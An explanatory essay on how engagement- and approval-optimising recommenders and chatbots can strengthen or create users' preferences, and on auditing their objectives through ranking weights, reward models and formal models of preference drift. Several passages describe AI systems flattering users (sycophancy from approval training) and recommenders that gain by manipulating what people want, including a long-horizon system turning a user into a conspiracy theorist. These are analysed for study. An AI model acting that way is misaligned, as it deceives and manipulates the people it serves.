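# How engagement- and approval-optimising systems strengthen existing preferences, and how their objectives are audited

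## What does a system optimise when it optimises engagement or approval?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large stock to show a given person. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, list the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. A chatbot writes its answer instead of choosing one from a stock, but the companies that run feeds and chatbots improve them in much the same way. They record how people respond, train a model to predict the response, and adjust the product to improve the predicted response.

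A feed mostly optimises engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent on the service. A chatbot mostly optimises approval, meaning a user's favourable judgement of an output, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Paid raters often make these judgements in place of users. Engagement and approval are both proxies, measurable quantities used in place of something harder to measure, such as benefit to the user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as ordinary behaviours that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Under this definition, the correlation is an assumption, and the party who benefits may not be the user.

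A system's objective is whatever its developers train, tune and select it to maximise. In practice, this objective is spread over several formulas, datasets and decisions, which is easiest to see by following a post into a feed.

### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Stray and colleagues, whose group included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describe a simplified pipeline that many real recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough algorithm then narrows perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced this process through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. When a user opens X's "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't.

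The core step is ranking, in which a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on a candidate post, such as liking, replying to or reposting it. X's default model makes 15 such predictions per post. The predictions draw on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, adopts the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that most feeds are built around one question: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?

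The software then combines the predictions into one score. The general rule is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p_k is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and w_k is the weight of that action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights, unlike the probabilities, are the platform's judgements about how much each reaction is worth. Data can show whether a predicted probability is accurate, but not whether a weight is correct.

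A small example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on that judgement. Suppose a user has a 12% chance of liking a post about new library hours and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post complaining about missed bin collections, the chances are 6% and 5%. If a like and a reply each weigh 1, the library post scores 0.13 and the complaint 0.11, so the library post goes on top. Raise the weight of a reply to 10 and the scores become 0.22 and 0.56. The complaint now wins easily, although nothing about the user, the posts or the predictions has changed. (A tenfold weight is not far-fetched; in X's 2023 code a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.)

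Because the rule is a sum, it also sets an exchange rate. Enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights are. And the sum does not record why somebody reacts. As The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, puts it, the algorithms predict what you will engage with, whether you like it or it riles you. There is a partial corrective in predictions of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", which had a high weight in Twitter's formula according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

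Platforms rarely rank posts by the score alone. Many also use signals unrelated to engagement, such as the credibility of a source. X adjusts some scores after the model computes them. With the default settings in the code, it multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.5625. A re-ranking step then compares the top posts with one another, for instance to break up a run of posts by the same author, and the software inserts advertisements. *Recommended Selves* adds that platforms typically want the extra variety because it helps engagement in the longer run, so this step may also serve engagement.

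### How developers train a chatbot on human judgements

A chatbot starts out as a language model that its developers have trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. That training alone gives no particular reason for an answer to be helpful. Developers therefore add a stage of training on human feedback. They have the model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which one is better. With a large number of these comparisons in hand, they train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. In the standard method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

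P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50% for no gap, about 73% for a gap of 1 and about 88% for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from the model they started with, because optimising without this limit tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Ratings from live users, such as thumbs-up clicks, can supply more training labels. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but human choices still define what counts as better.

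A feed's ranking model predicts what one particular person will do, but a chatbot's reward model usually predicts what raters in general prefer. The chatbot has learned that general preference before a given user types anything. If raters lean even slightly towards answers that agree with them, the chatbot can become sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with or flatter users where the facts or their interests do not warrant it. A sycophantic chatbot can cater to a user's views using only what she has just typed, whereas a feed first needs some record of her or of people like her.

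### Four levels of one objective

There are at least four places to look for the objective of a feed or chatbot, and the objective found in each can be different. The entries below are hypothetical examples and do not describe any particular company.

| Level | In a feed | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The company's stated goal | Time that users find worthwhile | Helpful and honest answers |
| The metric chosen for it | Minutes per visit, or answers to a survey | Share of answers that get a thumbs-up |
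| The weights or labels used in training | Weights for likes, replies and shares | Raters' choices between two answers |
| The test before launch | More watch time in a trial, other metrics steady | A higher approval rate than the current version |

Stray and colleagues give a worked example based on their experience of large platforms. A news service wants its readers to become more tolerant of other political views. Tolerance is hard to measure, so the team measures diversity instead, by asking human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. Engineers train a model to predict the raters' answers and use its predictions to help rank articles. The service then runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. If diversity goes up and engagement goes down, teams inside the company have to negotiate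 over whether the gain is worth the loss.

The goal can get lost at any of these steps. Readers may see more diverse articles without becoming more tolerant, and Stray and colleagues call the evidence on that link mixed. The model's predictions may drift from what raters would say. The new ranking may work as its designers hoped but never launch because it reduces engagement too much. Stray and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people use it to make important decisions, as when teachers start to teach to the test.

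*AgentX* (2026), a paper on AI agents that propose and test changes to an industrial recommender, documents a launch review in which the aim was to raise watch time while keeping measures of user experience steady. The agents proposed a new ranking signal, "post-consumption value", because they hypothesised that the existing scores made too little use of what people do after consuming an item. This signal appears to reflect benefit to users more closely than watch time does, but it was a candidate for launch as a way to increase watch time.

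This suggests that the test a company uses to decide which changes to launch deserves more attention than it usually gets. A company that makes hundreds of small changes a year and keeps the ones that raise watch time is selecting for watch time, even if the scoring formula doesn't include it and the people who wrote the stated goal are sincere. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) says that companies usually optimise these systems for engagement, retention or revenue, and not necessarily for users' well-being. Those three goals can also diverge. A subscription service mainly needs people to stay subscribed, and Stray and colleagues note that current recommenders struggle with such long-term outcomes.

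### Revealing, strengthening and creating a preference

Feeds rely mostly on revealed preferences (those inferred from what people do) rather than stated preferences (those people report when asked), because platforms have vastly more data on behaviour than on survey answers. But someone may reply to every post that infuriates her and say, when asked, that she would rather not see them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of X, which found that the ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest. Surveys are imperfect too, because the wording of a question affects the results and people adjust their answers to look good.

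The argument about amplification starts from the fact that both kinds of preference can change. Suppose a resident, Ruth, mildly dislikes her local council because it failed to collect her bins twice last year. She would rate it 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. She joins a social network, and over six months complaints about the council fill more of her feed and she clicks on more of them. At least three different sequences of events could have produced this record.

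The system may only have revealed Ruth's dislike of the council. In that case, its predictions about her improved and it showed her more complaints, but she clicked on them just as she would have on her first day, and she still gives the council a 4. This is content amplification, which means that the feed shows a kind of content more often than a named baseline, such as a chronological feed, would.

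Alternatively, months of complaints have strengthened her resentment towards the council. It is still about bins, but her rating has dropped to 1 and she brings the subject up at dinner. This is preference amplification, in which repeated interaction with the system strengthens a preference she already had.

The feed could also have caused preference creation, in which a system gives someone a preference or belief they did not have before. For example, Ruth may have had no opinion of the council's housing officers until a run of posts led her to believe that they take bribes and to resent them for it. A chatbot could also have any of these effects. If Ruth types in her complaint about the bins, the reply may help her word it, feed her anger, or suggest a corrupt motive she had not considered.

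Clicks rise in all three histories, so a researcher cannot tell them apart from click logs. The researcher needs a measure of Ruth's views from before she joined, and an estimate of what she would think now if she had used a different feed or none, since the council may have got worse. Even with good data, it can be unclear whether a dislike is new or an old one has grown stronger. The same change in Ruth's views will appear as a stronger old dislike if the survey covers only "the council", and as a new dislike if it covers each department.

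Real feeds have the same ambiguity. Emily Weinstein, who co-directs Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, says in Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026) that feeds reflect teenagers' interests with distortions, "like fun house mirrors". One keen gamer showed her a feed full of games, rapid-cut film montages, and ads for sports betting and online gambling. The games presumably reflect a taste he already had. Nobody can tell from the feed whether the ads met a wish to gamble or helped to produce one.

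The claim that these systems mostly strengthen tastes and grievances people already have, and only rarely create new ones, needs testing against evidence. If it is right, a feed is most dangerous to people who arrive with a grievance, but if it is wrong, people who arrive without one are at risk too. Nature Asia (2026) summarises research by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues on nearly 5,000 X users, in which switching on the "For You" algorithm appeared to shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. The shift could reflect new opinions or the growth of latent ones, so the finding casts some doubt on the claim but does not refute it.

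The other claim is that judging a system takes both an outcome audit, which examines what the system shows or says and its effects on people, and an objective audit, which examines what its developers built it to maximise and what that rewards. An outcome audit might establish that complaints make up 40% of Ruth's feed, but it could not easily establish whether they were there because the system gave replies a heavy weight or because she kept looking for them. Objective audits also have limits, and the first is access. The code that X released in 2025 names 30 ranking weights but sets them all to zero by default, and the real values are held elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer observe that a reader can see which reactions the system predicts but not which ones it rewards. X did publish ranking weights in August 2026, according to Li and Gao, but even a complete set of weights would not show whether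 Ruth's opinion of her council had changed.

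## How can such a system strengthen a preference that was already there?

Ruth's three histories differ in what happens to her opinion of the council between one click and the next. Anyone who builds a formal model of a recommender has to write that step as an equation. The rest of the loop is fairly uncontroversial. The feed shows Ruth an item, she clicks or doesn't, and the system updates its estimate of her tastes, which affects what she sees next. Standard recommenders treat tastes as fixed, whereas models of preference amplification add a step in which seeing or reacting to an item changes them.

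The loop can go wrong even without that step. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users with fixed tastes and a recommender that retrained on their choices. When the recommender always showed people the items it predicted they would like most, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another, because the system learned from data that its own earlier choices had shaped. Mixing in some random items made popularity more stable and the predictions more accurate. Ruth's feed could presumably fill with complaints in a similar way because of a few early clicks, even if her opinion of the council didn't change.

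### A click that raises interest

A simple model in which tastes do move comes from Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. It describes a person's interest in an item as a number m, which is positive if she likes the item, negative if she dislikes it and zero if she is indifferent. When the recommender shows her the item, she clicks with probability

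σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

This is the formula that turns a gap between two reward-model scores into a probability, with her interest in place of the gap. She clicks half the time at m = 0, more often if she likes the item and less often if she dislikes it. If she clicks, her interest rises by a small amount d. If she sees the item and doesn't click, it falls by d. On average, then, each showing changes her interest by

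d × σ(m) − d × (1 − σ(m)) = d(2σ(m) − 1)

Suppose d is positive. The bracket has the same sign as m, so interest drifts away from zero in whichever direction it already leans. With d = 0.01, someone at m = 1 gains about 0.0046 per showing on average, and someone at m = −1 loses as much. By m = 3 the average gain has nearly doubled to 0.009. Jiang and colleagues prove that interest with this kind of outward drift eventually goes to plus or minus infinity if the system keeps showing the item, and they call this outcome degeneracy. (Infinity is less dramatic than it sounds, since the click probability already exceeds 99% at m = 5.)

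When a person's interest is exactly zero, its average change is also zero, but the first showing still moves it up or down by d. The drift then favours that direction. A person who starts out indifferent therefore also ends up with a strong like or dislike, at random, so even a model of pure reinforcement produces some new preferences.

The model assumes that scrolling past an item makes a person like it slightly less, although she may just have been in a hurry. If d is negative, a click lowers her interest, as when someone has read enough about a subject, and her interest drifts back towards zero. In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew d at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items had a negative d. They state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their theorem supports this only for items with a positive d.

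### Growth from a small interest and growth from none

Jiang and colleagues also analyse a version without chance, in which each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

m(t+1) = (1 + k)m(t) + b

Here k is the rate at which exposure multiplies the interest a person already has, and b is a push that exposure gives regardless of that interest. When k is not zero, the solution is

m(t) = (m(0) + b/k)(1 + k)^t − b/k

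The following table applies the formula to some invented values.

| k | b | Interest at the start | Interest after 50 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.15 | A weak liking grows |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference lasts |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.1 | A new liking appears |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.95 | A mild dislike turns into a liking |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | A weak liking fades |

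The top row shows preference amplification. Interest grows by 5% a step, which multiplies it by about 11.5 over 50 steps. With b = 0, a person who starts with no interest never acquires any, so this system can only strengthen existing preferences. With a push of b = 0.01 per step, interest grows from zero to about 2.1. This is preference creation, and the new preference ends up stronger than the amplified one in the top row. The same push can turn a mild dislike into interest, but people who start below the tipping point of −b/k, here −0.2, become more hostile.

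In this model, b alone determines whether a feed only amplifies interests or also creates them. Even a small b matters because k multiplies whatever b has produced. This also makes creation easy to miss. A researcher who first surveyed the person in the third row after ten steps would find an interest of about 0.13, watch it grow, and record amplification.

The last row has a negative k, which crudely models boredom. Jiang and colleagues show that interest stays bounded whenever k lies between −2 and 0, however often the system shows the item.

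### Why accurate prediction speeds up the drift

To see what the recommender contributes, Jiang and colleagues put the click model into a simulation with 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, a recommender showed the user five of them. They compared five ways of choosing:

- a random recommender;
- an "oracle" that knows the user's current interests exactly and shows her the top five items;
- an "optimal oracle" that instead shows the five items with the largest d, for which her interest grows fastest;
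- UCB, an algorithm that tries every new item once and then gives extra credit to items it has seldom shown;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item from the data so far and shows the items with the highest draws.

The user's interests moved away from their starting values fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling and UCB, and much more slowly under the random recommender. Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items.

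Accuracy speeds up the drift because a person is most likely to click on the items she already likes most, and each click makes her like them more. A less accurate recommender shows her more items that she ignores. However, adding a little random error to the oracle made the drift faster, because the error occasionally brought up an item with a larger d, which then stayed near the top. The drift slowed again as the error grew. The optimal oracle is an odd benchmark because it selects items by how quickly they will change the user. An ordinary ranking model does not try to predict this, though a system that plans over future behaviour might.

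Exploration slows the drift, and so does a large stock of items, at least for recommenders that explore. With up to 10,000 items to try, UCB and Thompson sampling showed each one less often. Under both oracles, the drift was faster with a larger stock, because there were more extreme items to find. A stock of fixed size can only delay the drift, because a system that keeps running must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend continuous random exploration and a stock that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system can cap how often it shows any one item.

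It isn't clear how reassuring this is for real feeds. They constantly receive new posts, but an "item" in the paper can also be a whole category, and new categories appear much less often. Ruth might see complaints about the council every day, even if she never sees the same one twice.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) compares a frozen Netflix recommendation algorithm with one that Netflix kept improving for 60 days, in an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers. The improvements raised engagement and moved recommendations towards better-matched titles of middling popularity, so better prediction did not simply push everyone towards the hits. But the study measures how viewing spreads across titles, and one subscriber's tastes could still narrow while total viewing became more varied.

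### When items share features

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a click on one item gives no information about any other. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), from Harvard and Facebook, object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* that this leaves out the essence of how recommenders work. They instead model a recommender based on matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each user and item with a short list of numbers. A film's numbers might stand for its genre and length, and a user's for how much she values each. Multiplying each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and adding the products gives a score s. The system predicts that she will like the film with probability σ(s) and tends to recommend items with high scores.

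The user's actual probability of liking the item is a little more extreme than the prediction:

true probability = σ(s) + γ × a(s) × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The sensitivity γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed. The term a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift, r(s), is strongest for mild likes and dislikes and nearly vanishes for firm ones. If γ is 0.5 and an item scores 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance that the user likes it, while the true chance is about 83%. Because she likes such items more often than predicted, the system raises their scores. Her true probability of liking them then rises too, so the new prediction is also too low.

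Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process could settle only at complete indifference to everything, and that it moves away from that point. If the item features are uncorrelated, each non-zero score keeps growing in size without changing sign. In their simulations, which used synthetic items as well as film and song ratings, the chance of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1, and did so faster for more sensitive users.

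The result depends heavily on how the model defines the user. Her taste consists only of the system's score plus a push in the same direction, so if the system revises its estimate of her for any reason, her taste changes with it. It is therefore unsurprising that her taste drifts.

The simulations of problematic content are more informative because they compare remedies. Kalimeris and colleagues started with users whose tastes leaned towards a rare type of item, then removed most of those items from the stock. Even when the type made up only 0.1% of the stock, the system became steadily more likely to recommend it to these users, because their reactions to ordinary items with similar features led the system towards it. Updating the system's estimate of each user more slowly worked better than removing items, because the system then fitted less closely to early reactions.

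Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommendations, in a three-week trial with 37,000 users in each group. For users whose recent viewing averaged more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, the trial cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. The treated group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the result fits that account rather awkwardly. If repeated exposure had made people like these videos more, showing fewer of them should probably have reduced engagement. The increase suggests that the feed had been showing some users more of these videos than they wanted. The trial did not measure users' tastes, so it cannot show whether exposure had strengthened them.

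Matrix factorisation does not always favour sensitive content either. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares the share of items with content warnings in users' histories to the share in their recommendations. On the film data, a matrix-factorisation method recommended a smaller share of these items than users' histories contained, while a recommender that showed everyone the most popular films amplified them most. The comparison covers a single round of recommendations, so it does not test the worry that feedback strengthens preferences over many rounds.

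Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a different rule, biased assimilation, under which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1. The affinity between them, p·q, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each recommendation, p becomes

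p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets the size of the step. If the system repeats one item, a person with any positive affinity for it converges on it, and a person with negative affinity converges on its opposite. The convergence is fast. With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.17 reaches about 0.76 after 20 showings. A system that aims for high ratings thus has an almost trivial job: find any item on the right side of each user and keep showing it.

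A person with zero affinity for an item doesn't move in this model, but an item can combine several topics, so a preference for one can create a preference for another. Suppose the first number stands for resentment about missed bin collections and the second for the belief that housing officers take bribes. Ruth starts at (1, 0), and the feed keeps showing her a post that combines the two, at (0.8, 0.6). Her initial affinity for it is 0.8, all of it from the bins. After 20 showings with η = 0.1 she is at about (0.86, 0.51). (The figure for the bins falls only because the model keeps the arrow's length fixed.) She has acquired a new belief because the post also matched a grievance she already had. The line between amplifying a preference and creating one is therefore blurry even in a model that contains only reinforcement.

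Dean and Morgenstern point out that personalisation can erase the differences between people without polarising them into two camps. If each user gets the closest available item, everyone near that item converges on it, which they call mode collapse. Turning off personalisation wouldn't solve the problem, because earlier work on the same rule found that a population shown the same content splits towards two poles.

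They propose recommending a random mixture of items, chosen so that the items' pulls on the user's preferences roughly cancel and her preferences stay close to where they began. Recommending the item closest to her preferences fails because it always pulls them towards that item. The mixture works if the available items are varied enough, the user becomes less easily influenced over time, and the system knows or can infer her initial preferences. The last condition is hard to meet if Ruth joins a feed after years of exposure to others.

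### Users who pull back

In all these models, exposure leads to more of the same because nothing holds the user in place. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, add an anchor: each user has an inherent profile that keeps drawing her back. If u₀ is the inherent taste and v the item she consumes, her taste changes according to

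u(t+1) = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u(t)

where α is the pull of the item and β the pull of the anchor. Take a person with an inherent taste of 0.2 who always consumes an item at 1, and set α to 0.5 and β to 0.15, two of the values in the paper's experiments. Her taste rises to about 0.82 and stops. That is still a large change, but it has a limit, and if she gives up the item her taste returns to 0.2.

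Chee and colleagues use the model to test whether adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective would help. They assume that the platform never recommends harmful items but that users can find them elsewhere. If the designers treat tastes as fixed, the penalty changes nothing, because the system already shows users what they are most likely to click on, which is also the best way to keep them from looking elsewhere. The penalty changes the recommendations only if the recommender accounts for changing tastes. In simulations that started from real ratings of action films, such a recommender cut the chance of a harmful choice from 7.1% to 5.5% and raised the click rate from 78% to 81%.

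*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. In one simulation, a user has an innate opinion of −1 and the platform keeps recommending content at +1. Her opinion drifts the furthest if she responds passively, but returns to −1 if she clicks less and less. If she adjusts her clicking as she goes, she ends each period within a set distance of her innate opinion.

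Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, go furthest in accounting for users' own choices. They set out to explain why automated accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations tend to end up with more extreme videos, while the browsing records of real people suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

The simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from Far Left to Far Right. The extreme topics have fewer items, which appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender shows users items that similar users have consumed. In one version, users pick at random from 20 recommendations, as a naive automated account would. For those who start with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the other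 version, users choose according to their own tastes, and on average they consume less Far Left and Far Right content than they would if they chose this way from the whole catalogue. Users who start in the centre rarely choose Far Left or Far Right items, so the system rarely recommends those items to them.

This happens because the content is niche, and the model would treat videos on Japanese carpentry the same way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues make only a modest claim for the result, comparing it to an "existence proof" that a simple model can reconcile the two sets of findings. They tried only one set of parameters. More importantly, tastes in their model never change, so it can't show whether feeds strengthen preferences. It does show that an audit using automated accounts may find content amplification that people with settled tastes would not experience.

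### What data could decide between the models

Jiang and colleagues, Kalimeris and colleagues, and Dean and Morgenstern all assume some rule by which exposure increases liking, and they find that preferences grow stronger. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assume fixed tastes, so they could not have found such growth. Because these papers assume how preferences behave, citing them as evidence of how people actually change would be circular. They are more useful for conditional claims. If exposure does increase liking, then accurate targeting probably speeds the process up, some randomness in the feed slows it down, and removing most of the harmful items may not protect the people most drawn to them.

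Researchers can't work out the missing rule from click logs, just as they couldn't use them to tell Ruth's three histories apart. A person's past choices may cause her later ones, or both may reflect a stable taste that the researcher can't see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to the economist James Heckman's work in 1981.

A good test would randomly vary how much of some content people see, measure their attitudes before and after, and plot each person's change in attitude against their starting point. If exposure amplifies existing attitudes, the slope should be greater than in the control group. If it creates new ones, people who started at zero should move too. The control group matters because measurement error alone makes extreme answers look milder the second time. Another survey some months after the exposure ended would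 show whether there is an anchor like the one in Chee and colleagues' model.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which 2 million users received randomly chosen posts while 6 million kept the personalised feed. Over a month, views of toxic posts, mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority, fell by 27%, but shares fell by only 20% because people shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw. Users who had previously seen few toxic posts saw about three more than their usual ten, but did not share more of them. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and could rule out changes as small as five percentage points. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by 0.16%.

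This counts against any model in which tastes respond quickly to the feed, and the results for users with little prior exposure are some evidence against a large b. But I don't think it shows that tastes are fixed. The experiment removed personalisation from people who had already used it, and a preference that took years to build up might not fade in a month. The 0.16 figure also comes from Kalra's model, which assumes that underlying preferences are fixed.

 

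*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that shows the system's half of the loop. To encourage users to go to bed, a short-video platform boosted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

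On this account, the campaign revealed a taste that users already had. As evidence, Luo and colleagues report that later feeds shifted towards related content and that the effects varied with how much of that content users had seen before. But they infer the existing taste from behaviour, and a week of celebrity videos could also have created it in some users.

The two may be hard to separate even in principle, because people partly learn what they like from what they try. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who infers her own preferences from past consumption. She learns her true tastes if her experiences are varied enough, but if the same features always appear together, more experience adds little information and a mistaken preference can persist or grow. Someone who only ever sees complaints about bins alongside rumours of bribery may not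 know which keeps her reading, so her answer to a survey would be a guess.

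## When would it gain by changing what people want?

In most of the models above, the recommender strengthens Ruth's tastes only as a side effect of showing her what she will probably click on. A system that scored better once her tastes had changed would be more worrying, because training would then favour recommendations that change them. The claim that feeds only amplify existing tastes would also be harder to defend, since the tastes that raise the score most might not be ones Ruth already has.

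### Russell's argument and a simpler explanation

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers an algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that users click on what it shows them. He argues that the algorithm can raise click-through more by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become more predictable, than by showing them things they like. He also says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

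The system needs users who will reliably click on something it can show them. Being predictable isn't sufficient, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worthless to the platform. One strong taste is enough, since the system chooses what to show.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences to make them more predictable, but doubted that existing systems did. Making people more predictable is hard, so he expected any gain from it to be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on. He also distinguished changing people's preferences from giving them information. If a feed introduces someone to a YouTube channel she has never heard of, her next few clicks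 may become easier to predict even though she wants the same things as before.

One of the people who replied, reallyeli, had a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and watching it makes them more extreme. The algorithm doesn't need to be rewarded for changing anyone. Another respondent, SamClarke, thought it didn't matter whether an algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", because training can select a model that changes preferences if doing so is a good way to reduce the error that training minimises.

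As a test, Reallyeli then asked whether training would still select a model that shows extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. Reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use nearly the same test to define when a system exploits "user tampering", their term for a recommender's manipulation of opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. A system does so if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. A feed that radicalises people purely as a side effect does not meet this definition. It is hard to see how anyone could apply the test to a real feed, because they would have to retrain it on people whose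 preferences never change.

### Counting one click or many

Whether a system has anything to gain depends on its objective's time horizon, which is how far into the future the score counts. Suppose a feed shows Ruth one post about the council each day. She has a 30% chance of clicking on a complaint about bins. For a rumour that housing officers take bribes, the chance is only 20%, because she has no interest in housing officers yet. But the rumour makes her suspicious, and from the next day she clicks on posts about bribery half the time. (The numbers are invented.)

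| Posts shown | Expected clicks on day 1 | Expected clicks on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, then bins | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bribery, then bribery | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the objective counts only the next click, the system shows the complaint about bins. If it counts clicks on both days, the system starts with the rumour, because that loses 0.1 of a click today but gains 0.2 tomorrow.

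Suppose the rumour works on only some people, and the feed goes back to bins when it fails. Over two days, the feed gains on average by showing the rumour only if it has a better than 50% chance of working. Over ten days, a chance of about 6% is enough. This weakens zdgroff's objection that people are hard to change, since a long horizon can make even an unlikely change worth attempting. The problem of noise remains, because the system still has to learn from data that a post shown last week caused today's clicks.

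A system with a short horizon gains nothing from changing Ruth's tastes, but it may change them anyway. If she had a 35% chance of clicking on the rumour from the start, the system would show it to get that click, and she would end up just as suspicious as if changing her tastes had been the goal.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe how a longer horizon lets a system discover forms of influence that take many steps and gives slow influence time to increase the total score. In their example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100 because Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and each later step scores +100 because now he does. The total score is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

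Third, a longer horizon can reveal the drawbacks of influence. Clickbait gets the next click but leaves users disillusioned, so they click less later. A system that counts those later clicks has a reason to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people but introduces others.

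### How selection can lengthen a short horizon

Keeping a horizon short is also harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change their own future inputs. A feed can do this by changing what its users like or which users it has. If moderates leave because the feed bores them, the remaining users will be more extreme on average even if nobody's views have changed.

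Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it weren't there. The incentive to change someone's tastes should be hidden in this sense for a recommender that learns only from the next click, because the benefit arrives too late to affect the score.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden with a game in which a learner chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting adds half a point in the current round but subtracts a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still counted only the current round, but large populations often learned to cooperate.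 Learners that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when population-based training compared them, so it copied them.

The same thing happened in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changing interests into the simulation, so they showed only that population-based training increased the change, and only for recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, which worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

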